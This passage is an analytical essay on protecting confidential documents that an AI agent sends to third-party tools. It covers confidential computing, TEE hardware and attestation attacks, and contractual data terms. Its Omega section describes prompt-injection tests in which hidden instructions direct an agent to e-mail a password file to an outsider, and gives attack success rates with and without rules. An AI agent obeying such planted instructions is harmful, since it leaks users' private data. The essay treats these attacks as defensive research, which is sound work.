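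Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five original requirements: stateless computation, technically enforceable guarantees, no privileged access, no targeting of individuals, and software that outsiders can verify. Apple requires the host's firmware and operating system, as well as the confidential virtual machine, to be open to inspection and closed to administrators. For components that could leak user data if compromised, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software.

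This partly answers an objection to the original version, in which Apple made the hardware that was supposed to restrain Apple. A false report about one of those components should now require failures at two companies, but *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that users must also rely on more vendors, firmware and supply chains. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them.

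### Google's Private AI Compute

Google also has a service for its own devices. Google's *Private AI Compute* says the service supports suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of recordings. The design resembles Apple's in several ways. According to The Hacker News (2025), outside companies run relays that hide users' network addresses, anonymous tokens separate the login from the request, and nobody can log in to the machines with Google's AI chips through a shell (the usual form of remote login).

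Google uses AMD's technology for ordinary processors but runs its large models on its own AI chips, known as TPUs, for which it claims protection "comparable to a typical TEE". InfoQ (2025) reports a reader's objection that a TEE's manufacturer holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under compulsion. The objection is stronger for TPUs because Google designs the chips, operates the data centers and supplies the service, as Apple did in the first version of PCC.

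Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine the service. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers assessed the overall architecture and then studied selected components more closely. They found that, under certain conditions, timing differences at the relay could reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes the signal noisy.

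In its full report, NCC Group (2025) considered its coverage of the components reasonable overall but noted limits for several, including the public log, the handling of crash dumps, and the rules on which data may leave the system. The review was therefore less complete for some of the parts that matter most for confinement, since crash dumps can preserve a request after it should have disappeared and outgoing connections can carry it to someone else. Readers of the report also have to rely on NCC Group's judgment, while anyone with the skill and time can examine Apple's published images directly.

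PCC comes closest to meeting the seven conditions, though its published evidence does not fully meet the condition on inspectable code. Neither service would help the law firm directly, because each runs its owner's models for its owner's devices. The small company behind the contract checker would have to build an equivalent system for its own tool.

### Omega and its sandboxes

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. Each agent runs in a sandbox called a trustlet, with its own memory and no direct access to the network or disk. To call a tool, the agent must go through a central program, the orchestrator, which checks the call against written rules. The rules can restrict the server, the tool, the inputs and the number of calls, or require the user's approval.

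AMD's chips support several privilege levels within a virtual machine. Omega runs a small monitor at the highest level, the orchestrator at the next and the agents at the lowest, so an agent cannot alter the program that restricts it. The hardware report covers the monitor, which checks the rest of the software as it loads. Before submitting a task, the user can verify the processor, the graphics chip and this software. The result comes with a second report that identifies the agent, model and rules.

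In the main security test, the attackers hid instructions in the text that the agents read. In one case, they instructed an agent to e-mail the contents of a password file to a stranger. A rule allowing only approved addresses blocked the message.

| Attack | Success without rules | Success with Omega's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a legitimate action | 90% | 0% |
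| Opening forbidden files | 100% | 0% |
| Using privileged tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the steps or amounts of a task | 100% | 0%, if the user rejects the altered action |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because Bodea and colleagues designed both the attacks and the rules that stop them, and used imitation tools. The rules also only partly restored the agents' usefulness. The strongest model they tested made the correct tool call for 99% of requests in normal conditions, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with the rules.

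The prototype also lacks the separation by privilege level that the design depends on. Bodea and colleagues estimated from a small timing test that this separation would add at most 0.03% to the running time. The test does not show whether the finished sandbox would contain the code it runs.

Omega protects the agent but leaves external tools outside its confidential virtual machine. If the law firm's agent ran in Omega and the rules allowed a call to the contract checker, the draft would leave the protected area with the orchestrator's permission. The design calls for attestation of tools before agents use them, but assumes that a tool then behaves as its measurement implies. Bodea and colleagues left impersonation out of Omega's tests because they believed the design prevented it. Forough and colleagues mistakenly credit those tests with showing how easy it is to impersonate a tool server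 that lacks attestation.

The same structure would be more useful to the firm if the contract checker ran in a trustlet. The rules could then forbid long-term storage and every outgoing call, so that the checker could send out nothing except its answer to the firm. The operator would submit its program without publishing the source, and the firm would have to trust the orchestrator and the layers beneath it. Omega logs each application's actions, so the operator must not be able to read anything in the log that came from the draft.

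### Which tools fit inside

Some companies rent out TEEs for MCP servers. Phala Network's *MCP Hosting in TEE* lists servers for writing and running code in notebooks, opening designs in Figma, querying Supabase databases, generating speech with ElevenLabs and retrieving cryptocurrency data. It says that users don't need to trust the server operators or cloud providers. That claim is too strong for most of the listed tools. A speech server has to send the text to ElevenLabs, and a Figma server has to exchange data with Figma. The TEE can protect the data while it passes through the server, but it can't control what those companies do with it.

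The seven conditions separate tools by what they need to do with the data.

| Tool | Can it meet the conditions? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract checker with its own model | Yes | It needs only the draft and can erase it afterwards |
| Format converter or calculator | Yes | The answer depends only on the input |
| Search of a fixed reference collection | Yes, if the whole collection is inside | The query can stay in the TEE, though timing may give something away |
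| Analysis by another company's model | Only if that company's server also meets them | The data leaves the first TEE |
| Shared project database | No | It has to keep the data and show it to other people |
| E-mail | No | It has to deliver the text to someone else |

A shared database can still benefit from a TEE. Its attested code could guarantee that only five named lawyers can open a file, and the chip could keep the host from reading it. This policy is looser than confinement and closer to the controlled channels that Rushby describes. The firm would also need protection against rollback, in which the host restores an old copy of the stored data. An old copy might restore access that the firm had taken away from a sixth lawyer. Omega numbers its stored records with a protected counter to detect rollback.

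For a chain of tools, the firm would have to check each one, since a report from the contract checker doesn't cover a model in another TEE. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for combining attestations across such a chain while tracking freshness, revoked permissions and limits on what each party may pass on. The checker's attested code could verify the next server before sending it anything, but the checker's reviewers would then have to examine the next server's code too.

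Forough and colleagues concluded in their May 2026 survey that no broadly established framework yet combines the available parts into end-to-end protection for agents. Of the seven systems they compared in detail, only Omega and AttestMCP, a proposed extension to MCP, directly protected the integrity of tool calls. MCP itself had no attestation feature. They also found that no deployed system protected vector stores, the databases agents use to store documents and past conversations and search them by meaning.

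The hardware is much more common than these figures might suggest. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the research company IDC, in which 18% of organizations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. The survey covered confidential computing in general, so it doesn't show how many organizations use it to protect users from the organization itself.

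### What the protection costs

Confidential computing is far cheaper than computing on encrypted data, but measurements of its cost vary widely.

| Test | Set-up | Difference from running unprotected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks in Forough and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Bodea and colleagues, model only | H100 with AMD SEV-SNP, one request per second | Less than 3% in throughput |
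| Schambach and colleagues, one request at a time | Nvidia H200 with Intel TDX | 62.8% in throughput |
| Schambach and colleagues, 64 requests at a time | The same machine | 35.0% in throughput |

Schambach and colleagues used a small, eight-billion-parameter model with short inputs and outputs. Encrypting data between the chips adds a fixed delay, which probably slows small jobs proportionally more. This fits with the smaller gap for larger batches. The test with one request per second may show little difference because the graphics chip was idle part of the time. An operator should therefore measure its own tool instead of relying on the 4–8% figure.

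Schambach and colleagues found that, for a single request, the time between word fragments rose by 73.9%. At that rate, a contract check that normally takes 20 seconds to write its answer would take about 35. The law firm would hardly object, but an operator with thousands of customers might need more graphics chips. Adding the separate protection for the application on top of the confidential virtual machine had no measurable effect on speed.

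On complete agent tasks, Omega took 7% longer per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than containers, a lighter form of isolation with no protection from the host. Checking a tool call against the rules took 39.8 milliseconds, compared with about 1.67 seconds for the model to handle a request. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can reuse most of these results, so a user doesn't wait for all of them on every call.

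Starting a fresh environment for each draft would be a simple way to ensure that nothing from one call remains for the next. A confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start in Bodea and colleagues' tests. An Omega sandbox started 181 times faster, in about a tenth of a second, but this comparison left out the measured start-up and the separation by privilege level.

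## Attacks on the hardware when the operator controls the machine

A TEE can keep the operator from reading the draft only if the chip is sound. Chip makers designed server TEEs to withstand hostile software on the same machine. But whoever owns the machine can open the case and attach equipment to it, and in October 2025 researchers showed that such an attack can work with less than $1,000 worth of equipment.

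### Reading encrypted memory

The memory bus is the set of wires connecting a server's processor to its memory. Protected data crosses it only as ciphertext. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded this ciphertext with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, but they built theirs from secondhand parts. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which the machine's owner already has.

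The ciphertext gave away secrets because the encryption is deterministic. With a fixed key K, the ciphertext c depends only on the memory address a and the content m:

c = E(K, a, m)

If a program writes the same content to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus both times. Suppose the contract checker uses one block of memory to record whether a draft names a listed company. The operator could submit two drafts of its own, one that names such a company and one that doesn't, and note the ciphertext for each. As long as the key stayed the same, the operator could then tell which kind of draft a customer had sent without decrypting anything.

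Chuang and colleagues applied this principle to programs that sign data. Signing takes many small steps that depend on a secret key, and the repeated ciphertexts revealed the key piece by piece.

Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by mixing a value that changed with every write into its encryption, as Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026). That design protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, but Intel wanted its servers to protect up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption in existing processors, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

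### Forged reports that pass every check

The most valuable secret was the key used to certify an Intel machine's attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted it from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which means it had passed Intel's checks as fully trustworthy. They could then sign reports for programs that ran without any protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged report that passed at the highest trust level with nonsensical measurements.

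With such a key, the contract checker's operator could publish honest code, compute its measurement, and sign a report containing that measurement and the agent's random number. The report would pass the agent's checks even though the draft was in ordinary memory.

In the earlier example, a copying operator had a 1 in 20 chance of producing a false report that passes, so one successful check lowered the firm's estimate of copying from 10% to about 0.6%. If the operator owns the machine and has the necessary skills, the chance may be closer to 9 in 10. The estimate then falls only from 10% to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9), or about 9%.

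Chuang and colleagues tried their attack on software that people actually use:

| Target | What it does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BuilderNet | Assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX | The machine's operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection |
| dstack | Runs ordinary programs inside TDX | A notebook service and a chat program passed attestation while running unprotected |
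| Secret | Runs blockchain programs on private data inside SGX | One machine's key gave access to the master key for the whole network |
| A virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors | Signs data with OpenSSL, a common encryption library | The signing keys leaked despite AMD's newest protection against ciphertext attacks |

The BuilderNet test used a non-production instance, according to the Ritual engineer's review. The dstack result is directly relevant to tool servers because Phala rents out TEEs for MCP servers and its cloud runs on dstack.

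The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential mode without breaking the graphics chip, because the mode's protection depends on a TEE in the main processor. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could present a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own.

Two related attacks became public shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap also recorded ciphertext on the bus and extracted an SGX attestation key. Battering RAM made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which let an attacker reach protected data through the second address. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that both worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD require.

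### Why the makers' reply doesn't help the firm

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

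The makers assume that somebody trustworthy controls the building. That is reasonable for a company that rents machines in a well-guarded data center, where an outsider would have to get an interposer past the guards, install it in the right server and come back for the results. The assumption fails if the contract checker's operator keeps the server in its own office, because the TEE was supposed to keep out the same operator who is now responsible for physical security.

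Chuang and colleagues found that many services adopt server TEEs so that users won't have to trust whoever runs the data center, even though these TEEs rely on that party for physical security.

### A software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan

Some attacks require no physical access to the machine. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the third-generation server chips that were the first to support SEV-SNP.

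AMD derives the key that signs attestation reports from two things, a secret S stored in the chip and the version of its firmware. In simplified form, the chip computes a chain of hashes:

k₂₅₅ = S, and kᵥ₋₁ = H(kᵥ)

Firmware version v uses the value kᵥ. Anyone who has kᵥ can compute the values for older versions by hashing again, but nobody can reverse the hash to reach a newer one. An attacker who takes over version 3 therefore can't sign as version 4. But S is the start of the chain, so anyone who learns S can sign as any version.

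Shen and Qin combined two attacks. MilanLaunchy let them run their own code on the security processor inside the chip. It exploits a flaw, acknowledged by AMD in 2021, in code built permanently into the hardware. BadFuse then recovered S from the fuses that store it. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but not from changing them.

The attacker must have full administrative control of the host and replace the firmware on the motherboard. A server's owner can often do both remotely, but a customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine can do neither. Shen and Qin demonstrated the whole attack only on Milan. AMD's Threadripper PRO 5000WX workstation chips have the flaw behind MilanLaunchy but do not use the versioned keys.

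AMD issued a security brief on MilanLaunchy in May 2026. AMD responded to BadFuse by saying that an internal expert saw no need to act, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a known flaw.

This response doesn't address the main consequence, which is that BadFuse defeats AMD's protection against the 2021 flaw. That protection let customers check the firmware version in the attestation report and reject old versions, but someone with S can run old or malicious firmware and sign a report showing the newest version. The flaw behind MilanLaunchy is also permanent, so AMD can't remove it with an update.

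AMD can normally repair a software flaw and raise the version number, and the report then shows whether a machine has the repair. If a suspect controls a Milan machine, a report that it is up to date is no longer strong evidence that it is. The firm could have its agent reject every Milan processor, since attestation identifies the processor model.

The attack also weakens the argument about scope, because Shen and Qin needed only control of the host's software, which a TEE is supposed to protect against.

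### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

A relay attack passes off a genuine attestation report from one machine as another's. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines ways to combine attestation with TLS. Some designs, including one from Intel, send the attestation report in place of the usual server certificate. The agent's software can then check which program is at the other end, but not whose server it is.

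An attacker could therefore divert the connection to any server in the world that runs the same program in a TEE. This does little harm if every such server is sound, because another copy of an honest contract checker would also delete the draft. But if an attacker has broken even one, the draft can end up there. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura warn that a single compromised TEE could undermine all attested TLS connections, and TEE.fail has made it cheap to compromise one.

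A second analysis, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), covers attacks that remain after a designer has prevented such diversions. It examines reports that a server sends during the handshake, while the two sides are still setting up the connection. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to violate a stated security property, and found attacks on all seven methods they tested for linking the report to the connection.

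The common weakness is that the server sends its report before the two sides have finished deriving the keys that will encrypt the draft, so the report can't depend on those keys. An attacker in the middle can sometimes pass the report along and obtain keys of its own.

The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, which develop affected products, published security advisories. In July 2026, a proposed internet standard was withdrawn by its authors. By September, Privasys had switched to sending the report after the handshake, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues considered products from Edgeless Systems and Meta still vulnerable.

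This attack requires a private key that should never leave the TEE, and researchers disagree about how much access an attacker needs to get it. Sakurai argues that, in a well-designed system, an attacker could get the key only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues reply that poor random numbers could also make a key predictable. They point to a flaw that could cause AMD's Zen 5 processors to return numbers that weren't random enough while reporting success, though they do not claim that it broke any particular attested connection.

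Van Lare (2026) stresses in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw is in how software links a report to a connection and does not affect the hardware's root of trust. He works for Anjuna, which promotes its own design as a safer alternative, but the published analysis supports him on this point.

The remedy is to attest after the handshake, as in the draft standard where both ends compute a binding value from the connection's secrets. This stops an outsider from relaying someone else's report, but not an operator that has extracted an attestation key. The operator knows the secrets of its own connection, so it can compute the correct binding value and sign it with the extracted key.

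### Proving where a machine is

An attestation report identifies the code a machine is running but not where the machine is. The Ritual engineer's review gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. Anyone can run this firmware on a TDX machine in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data center.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, point out that the operator of an online service knows where its programs run, but its customers have no cryptographic way to check. Even if the contract checker's operator truthfully says that it rents from a large cloud host, the law firm has to take the operator's word for it.

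Several proposals would let the cloud host vouch for its machines. They rely on the chip maker's certificates, which tie each attestation key to one processor. An operator that compromises a server in its own office can forge attestation reports only for that server's processor. A verifier that accepts only processors on a cloud host's list would reject those reports.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), designed by Rezabek and colleagues, adds a report from either a TPM (the security chip that stores measurements) or a virtual TPM that the host supplies.

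1. The cloud host certifies that the TPM belongs to one of its machines.
2. The program in the TEE includes a hash of the TPM's key in its own attestation report.
3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge to both and compares the measurements that appear in both reports.

If the two reports come from different machines, the keys or measurements won't match. When a customer rents a whole physical server, DCEA also checks the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's servers with Intel TDX. AMD's reports currently lack some of the measurements that DCEA compares.

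Intel has a simpler approach, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), in which the owner signs a statement that it owns the machine with a certain identifier. The evidence from the machine includes the same identifier, so a verifier can match the two. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies that owners or fleet managers, not Intel, sign these statements.

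TEE Anchor uses the same idea for processors from several makers. An organization signs the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and the verifier compares the signed identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The verifier can also check a list of machines the organization no longer endorses. Sakurai tested the system with Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and an emulated version of Arm's CCA.

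| System | What the verifier checks | Measured delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCEA with a physical TPM | A signed report from the chip | About 550 ms |
| DCEA with a virtual TPM | A signed report from the host's virtual TPM | About 300 ms |
| TEE Anchor on Intel TDX | A signed processor identifier | 5.2 ms on top of the normal check |
| TEE Anchor on Intel SGX | A signed processor identifier | 5.5 ms on top of the normal check |

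Sakurai took the DCEA figures, which measure the time to obtain a TPM report, from an earlier paper on that system. The TEE Anchor figures cover only verification, so the table shows a larger gap than a direct comparison would. Even a half-second delay would hardly matter for a contract check, although it could add up for an agent that calls dozens of tools.

The availability of these endorsements matters more. The Ritual engineer's review found that Microsoft's Azure already signs endorsements for its confidential virtual machines. Google had no equivalent for TDX or SEV-SNP machines, though work on one was reportedly under way. Without an endorsement, an attestation report from a smaller hosting company looks the same as one from a machine in an attacker's possession.

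The Proof of Cloud Alliance offers an alternative when the owner won't sign. Its members verify in person that a provider controls a particular machine, and they plan to record the results in a shared register. At the time of the review, only the in-person checks were operating, and the public could not yet search the register.

### Who vouches for the location

All of these proposals require the firm to trust an organization again. In DCEA, that organization is the cloud host, which Rezabek and colleagues treat as a disinterested third party. They argue that a host would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from a physical attack on its own customers.

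This argument is good for the company but weaker for its employees. A technician who learned the target's name could profit from trading the shares while the employer bore the damage to its reputation. The attack takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual engineer's review, or three according to a news report that Schneier quotes. A large data center has guards, cameras and locked areas, so a technician would probably need accomplices or leave traces. The firm can't check any of these precautions from a signed identifier.

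The endorsement also depends on accurate records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe a data center operator that removes an endorsed machine from the building. The machine keeps its identifier and can still pass the check until the endorsement expires or the owner withdraws it. Endorsements created with Intel's software are valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

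An honest owner can prevent this if it remembers to factory-reset a machine when selling or retiring it. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that the reset gives the machine a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer matches.

The firm must also choose whose endorsements to accept, because any organization can set up TEE Anchor, including the small company behind the contract checker. If that company signed for the server in its own office, the signature would be valid and the identifiers would match. But the firm would learn only that the operator owns the machine, which is what it wanted to rule out.

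### Three cases

How much protection the hardware gives depends on who controls the machine. The comparison assumes the contract checker already meets the other conditions for confinement, such as inspectable code and no administrator access.

| | Operator owns the machine | Operator rents a virtual machine from a large cloud host | Operator colludes with the host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can attach an interposer | The operator | The host's staff | The host's staff, on the operator's behalf |
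| Who controls the firmware | The operator | The host | The host, on the operator's behalf |
| What an ordinary report proves against the operator | Very little | Little, until the firm knows whose machine it came from | Very little |
| What an endorsement from the host adds | It is missing, so the firm can refuse to connect | Evidence that the operator has no physical access | Nothing reliable |
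| Would a breach show in the report? | No | No, if the host's staff attack the machine | No |

When the operator owns the machine, the TEE offers little protection from the operator. It can still protect the draft from an intruder who breaks in over the network, or from an employee who has no access to the server room. The firm's best defense is to have the agent's software refuse any machine that lacks an endorsement from a host the firm trusts. This prevents the leak because the agent never calls the tool on that machine, but it also costs honest operators with their own servers the firm's business.

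The hardware is most useful when the operator rents a virtual machine, because the operator can't open the case or replace the firmware. The agent's software still has to confirm that the host's endorsement and the attestation report both belong to the connection it is about to use. Otherwise, the connection could lead to a second server in the operator's office. If both belong to the connection, the operator can't read the draft unless it finds another flaw.

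Many hosts also rent out whole physical servers, and a customer who rents one may control the hypervisor. If the host let such customers replace the firmware on a Milan server, the operator could rent one and try the software attack on a machine that the host had endorsed. To prevent this, the host would need to lock the firmware, or its endorsement would need to show whether the customer had rented the whole server.

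The firm still has to trust the host, but a large cloud company has less reason than the operator to care about one merger agreement, and may not know the draft is there. The Ritual engineer's review warns that a government could order a host to cooperate and forbid it to tell customers. A firm worried about this could accept only machines in certain countries, though a processor identifier alone does not show where a machine is.

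If the operator colludes with the host, the host can install an interposer or attack the firmware and still truthfully sign a statement that the machine is in its data center. DCEA doesn't help, since the host also certifies the TPM. Outside witnesses might notice if somebody moved a server, but an inspection can't rule out an interposer installed the next day.

Data that the firm never sent remains safe, and so does data under homomorphic encryption, because neither protection depends on the server's hardware. Multi-party computation across competing hosts would also help, because the operator would have to persuade several of them to collude, but few contract checkers are likely to offer it.

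## What contractual data terms guarantee

If the contract checker's operator has neither an encrypted version of its tool nor a server with a TEE, the law firm can still ask for a contract that limits what the operator may do with the drafts. If the operator breaks the contract, the firm can claim damages or ask a court to order the operator to stop. The contract alone doesn't prevent misuse, because the operator's staff can still open the drafts as easily as before.

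A contract also binds only the parties to it, so it does not bind a hacker or the company whose language model the checker uses.

Contracts are most useful with honest operators, which may never have decided how long to keep a draft. An operator that agrees to delete drafts after 30 days has to write a program to delete them. But the firm can't tell from the list of errors it receives whether that program runs, because the list is the same either way.

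### The usual terms

When the data is personal, companies usually put these terms in a data processing agreement, a contract that limits what one company may do with data it handles for another. A subprocessor is another company that the operator passes the data to for processing.

| Term | A typical promise | What it may leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The operator uses drafts only to provide the service | "Providing" the service may include improving it |
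| Retention | It deletes each draft after 30 days | Backups and error logs may have their own schedule |
| Training | It doesn't train models on drafts | It may still train on text without the names |
| Subprocessors | It uses only the companies on a list | It may add a company after sending an e-mail |
| Breach notice | It reports a breach within 72 hours | The clock starts when the operator learns of the breach |
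| Deletion | It erases everything when the contract ends | The firm's only evidence may be the operator's own certificate |
| Liability cap | It pays for losses up to the last 12 months' fees | The loss from a leaked merger may be thousands of times larger |

Only the breach notice could alert the firm to a leak, and only if the operator discovers the leak and admits it. Asana had good reason to cooperate, but it still took weeks to discover and disclose its leak.

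### Article 28 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, makes many of these terms compulsory. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 28 the two need a binding written contract that requires the processor to:

- follow the controller's documented instructions;
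- bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure;
- get the controller's authorization before it engages another processor, and impose the same duties on that company;
- help the controller deal with breaches and with people who ask to see or erase their data;
- delete or return the data at the end of the service, unless the law requires it to keep a copy;
- give the controller the information it needs to check compliance, and allow audits.

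If a subprocessor fails in its duties, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller. The firm could therefore claim against the contract checker's operator for a leak at the language model company. The firm can also authorize subprocessors in general terms, but the operator then has to tell it about each new one and give it a chance to object. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes counts as a controller for that use. Fines for breaking Article 28 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

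All of this applies only to personal data. The merger draft contains some, such as the directors' names and signatures, but the price and the target company's name are not. A data processing agreement could fully comply with Article 28 and still leave the most valuable facts in the draft unprotected, so the firm also needs a confidentiality clause that covers the whole document.

The EU is revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus. On October 21, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed on a position. A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council still had to negotiate it with the other EU institutions. The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording to clarify pseudonymization, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler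 compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The GDPR's existing Article 28 applies until those negotiations produce a law.

### Who has promised what to whom

If the firm uses the contract checker through ChatGPT, there are three relationships: between the firm and OpenAI, between OpenAI and the operator, and between the firm and the operator.

Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), the operator makes fairly strict promises. It may use a request only as needed to answer it or comply with the law. It must keep requests reasonably secure, process personal data only as the user has authorized, and promptly report any breach to OpenAI, but not to the firm. Because the operator makes these promises to OpenAI, the firm would have to persuade a court that it is entitled to enforce promises made for users' benefit before the court would consider the leak.

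OpenAI and the operator also agree that neither processes personal data on the other's behalf. The operator is therefore not OpenAI's subprocessor, and a data processing agreement between the firm and OpenAI does not cover the operator. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a user who enables an app instructs OpenAI to send the data to the app, uses the app at their own risk, and accepts that OpenAI is not responsible for the data after sending it. If the draft contains personal data and the GDPR applies, the firm probably needs its own Article 28 contract with the operator.

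Anthropic's arrangement relies more on the operator's public statements. Its directory terms require an operator that collects user information to publish a privacy policy and follow it. Users can read that policy, and a regulator may be able to punish an operator that breaks it.

Both platforms require the operator to cover claims against them that arise from its tool. If the firm sued the platform over a leak, the operator might have to pay the platform's costs, which would leave a small operator with less money to compensate the firm.

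### What the directories check

Anthropic automatically scans each server in its directory for policy compliance, then lists it as a "Community" connector by default. It may select listings that seem especially useful for a slower review, in which people test whether each tool works. Those that pass get a "Verified" label. Anthropic says this label is not a security audit and that the company does not control how developers handle data. Users can also add any server by its web address without any review.

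OpenAI asks more of operators before listing them. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a verified identity, proof of control over the server's domain, a video, and eight test cases. The tool should act in five of the cases and decline or ask for clarification in the other three. If the tool requires a login, the operator must supply a test account with sample data.

Reviewers can use a test account to check whether a tool works, but the account also lets the operator identify their requests. The operator could delete all data from that account and copy everything else.

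| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's privacy policy | Must describe what it collects, uses and shares | Must also give retention periods and any controls for users |
| Limits on collection | No conversation data beyond what the tool needs | Only the minimum data, and no health records, payment card data, government identifiers or passwords |
| Proof of domain ownership | Not required | Required |
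| Checks before listing | Automatic scan, plus a test of each tool for the Verified label | Automatic scans and a review based on test cases |
| Checks after listing | Optional tests at any time | Daily automatic scans and optional tests |
| Duty to monitor | None | None |

The daily scans can catch some changes made after approval. If the contract checker's operator added a request for "related correspondence" to the tool's description, OpenAI could hold the change and keep the approved description in use. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also forbid tools from requesting broad inputs just in case they prove useful. But a scan of descriptions misses changes made only to the code. Neither company's published checks include inspecting the operator's storage, staff access or suppliers.

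The platforms' main sanction is removal from the directory. An operator could lose a large share of its customers that way, but the platform first has to learn about the breach. Removal also doesn't retrieve any copies of the data.

### Negotiated agreements and click-through terms

A large law firm can negotiate with the operator and might get a ban on training with its data, a veto over new subprocessors, notice of breaches within 24 hours, a right to inspect, and a higher liability cap for breaches of confidentiality. A consumer who wants to check a rental agreement with the same tool can only accept the operator's standard terms or go elsewhere.

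The platforms also treat business customers' data differently from consumers' data. Anthropic does not train models on data from its Team and Enterprise plans, and trains on consumers' data only if they opt in. OpenAI does not train on app data from its Enterprise, Edu and Business customers by default. These promises bind only the platforms, so the operator could still train a model on the drafts unless its own terms forbid it.

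Consumer liability caps can be low. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a machine-written summary of Anthropic's consumer terms, gives the cap as six months of the user's payments or $100, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be $120. OpenAI's developer terms set a $100 limit on what OpenAI might owe an operator, but that limit doesn't cover what the operator might owe a user.

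In the EU, courts can refuse to enforce unfair standard terms against consumers, while a business is usually bound by the terms it signed.

The firm also cannot spend two weeks negotiating with each operator when its agent may call dozens of tools in an afternoon. Platforms do not negotiate for the firm either. Anthropic, for example, lists servers on standard terms. In practice, the firm would have to approve a short list of tools and block its agent from calling others.

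A higher liability cap protects the firm only up to the amount the operator can pay. An operator that charges $1,000 a month can agree to a $50 million cap, but it can't pay that much without insurance. The firm can ask to see the policy, though insurers often exclude the operator's deliberate wrongdoing.

### When a promise deters

Consider an operator that cares only about money and could sell the target's name. Let G be its gain from the sale, p the chance that somebody proves the breach, and L the loss it would then suffer. The promise restrains the operator only if

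p × L > G

Suppose the firm pays $1,000 a month and the contract caps liability at 12 months' fees, or $12,000. If the firm has a 5% chance of proving a breach, the operator's expected loss is 0.05 × $12,000 = $600, so any offer above $600 makes the breach profitable. If a trader offers $50,000, even certain proof would not deter the operator, because it would lose at most $12,000.

The same calculation applies to carelessness. An operator that expects to lose only $600 by not having a reliable deletion program has little financial reason to spend $5,000 building one.

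The cap may not hold for a deliberate breach. German law, for example, does not let a company exclude liability for intentional wrongdoing in advance. To avoid the cap, the firm would have to prove that the operator acted deliberately, which is harder than proving a leak. Even without the cap, the operator can lose only what it owns. If the firm's loss is $20 million but the operator has $200,000, then L is $200,000 and its expected loss is $10,000.

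An obvious reply is that operators have more to lose than damages. Customers may leave, regulators may impose fines, and selling information about a merger can be a crime. Repeat business is the easiest of these to put into the formula. If an operator earns a profit of m a month and has a chance s of surviving each further month, its expected future profit is

m(s + s² + s³ + …) = m × s / (1 − s)

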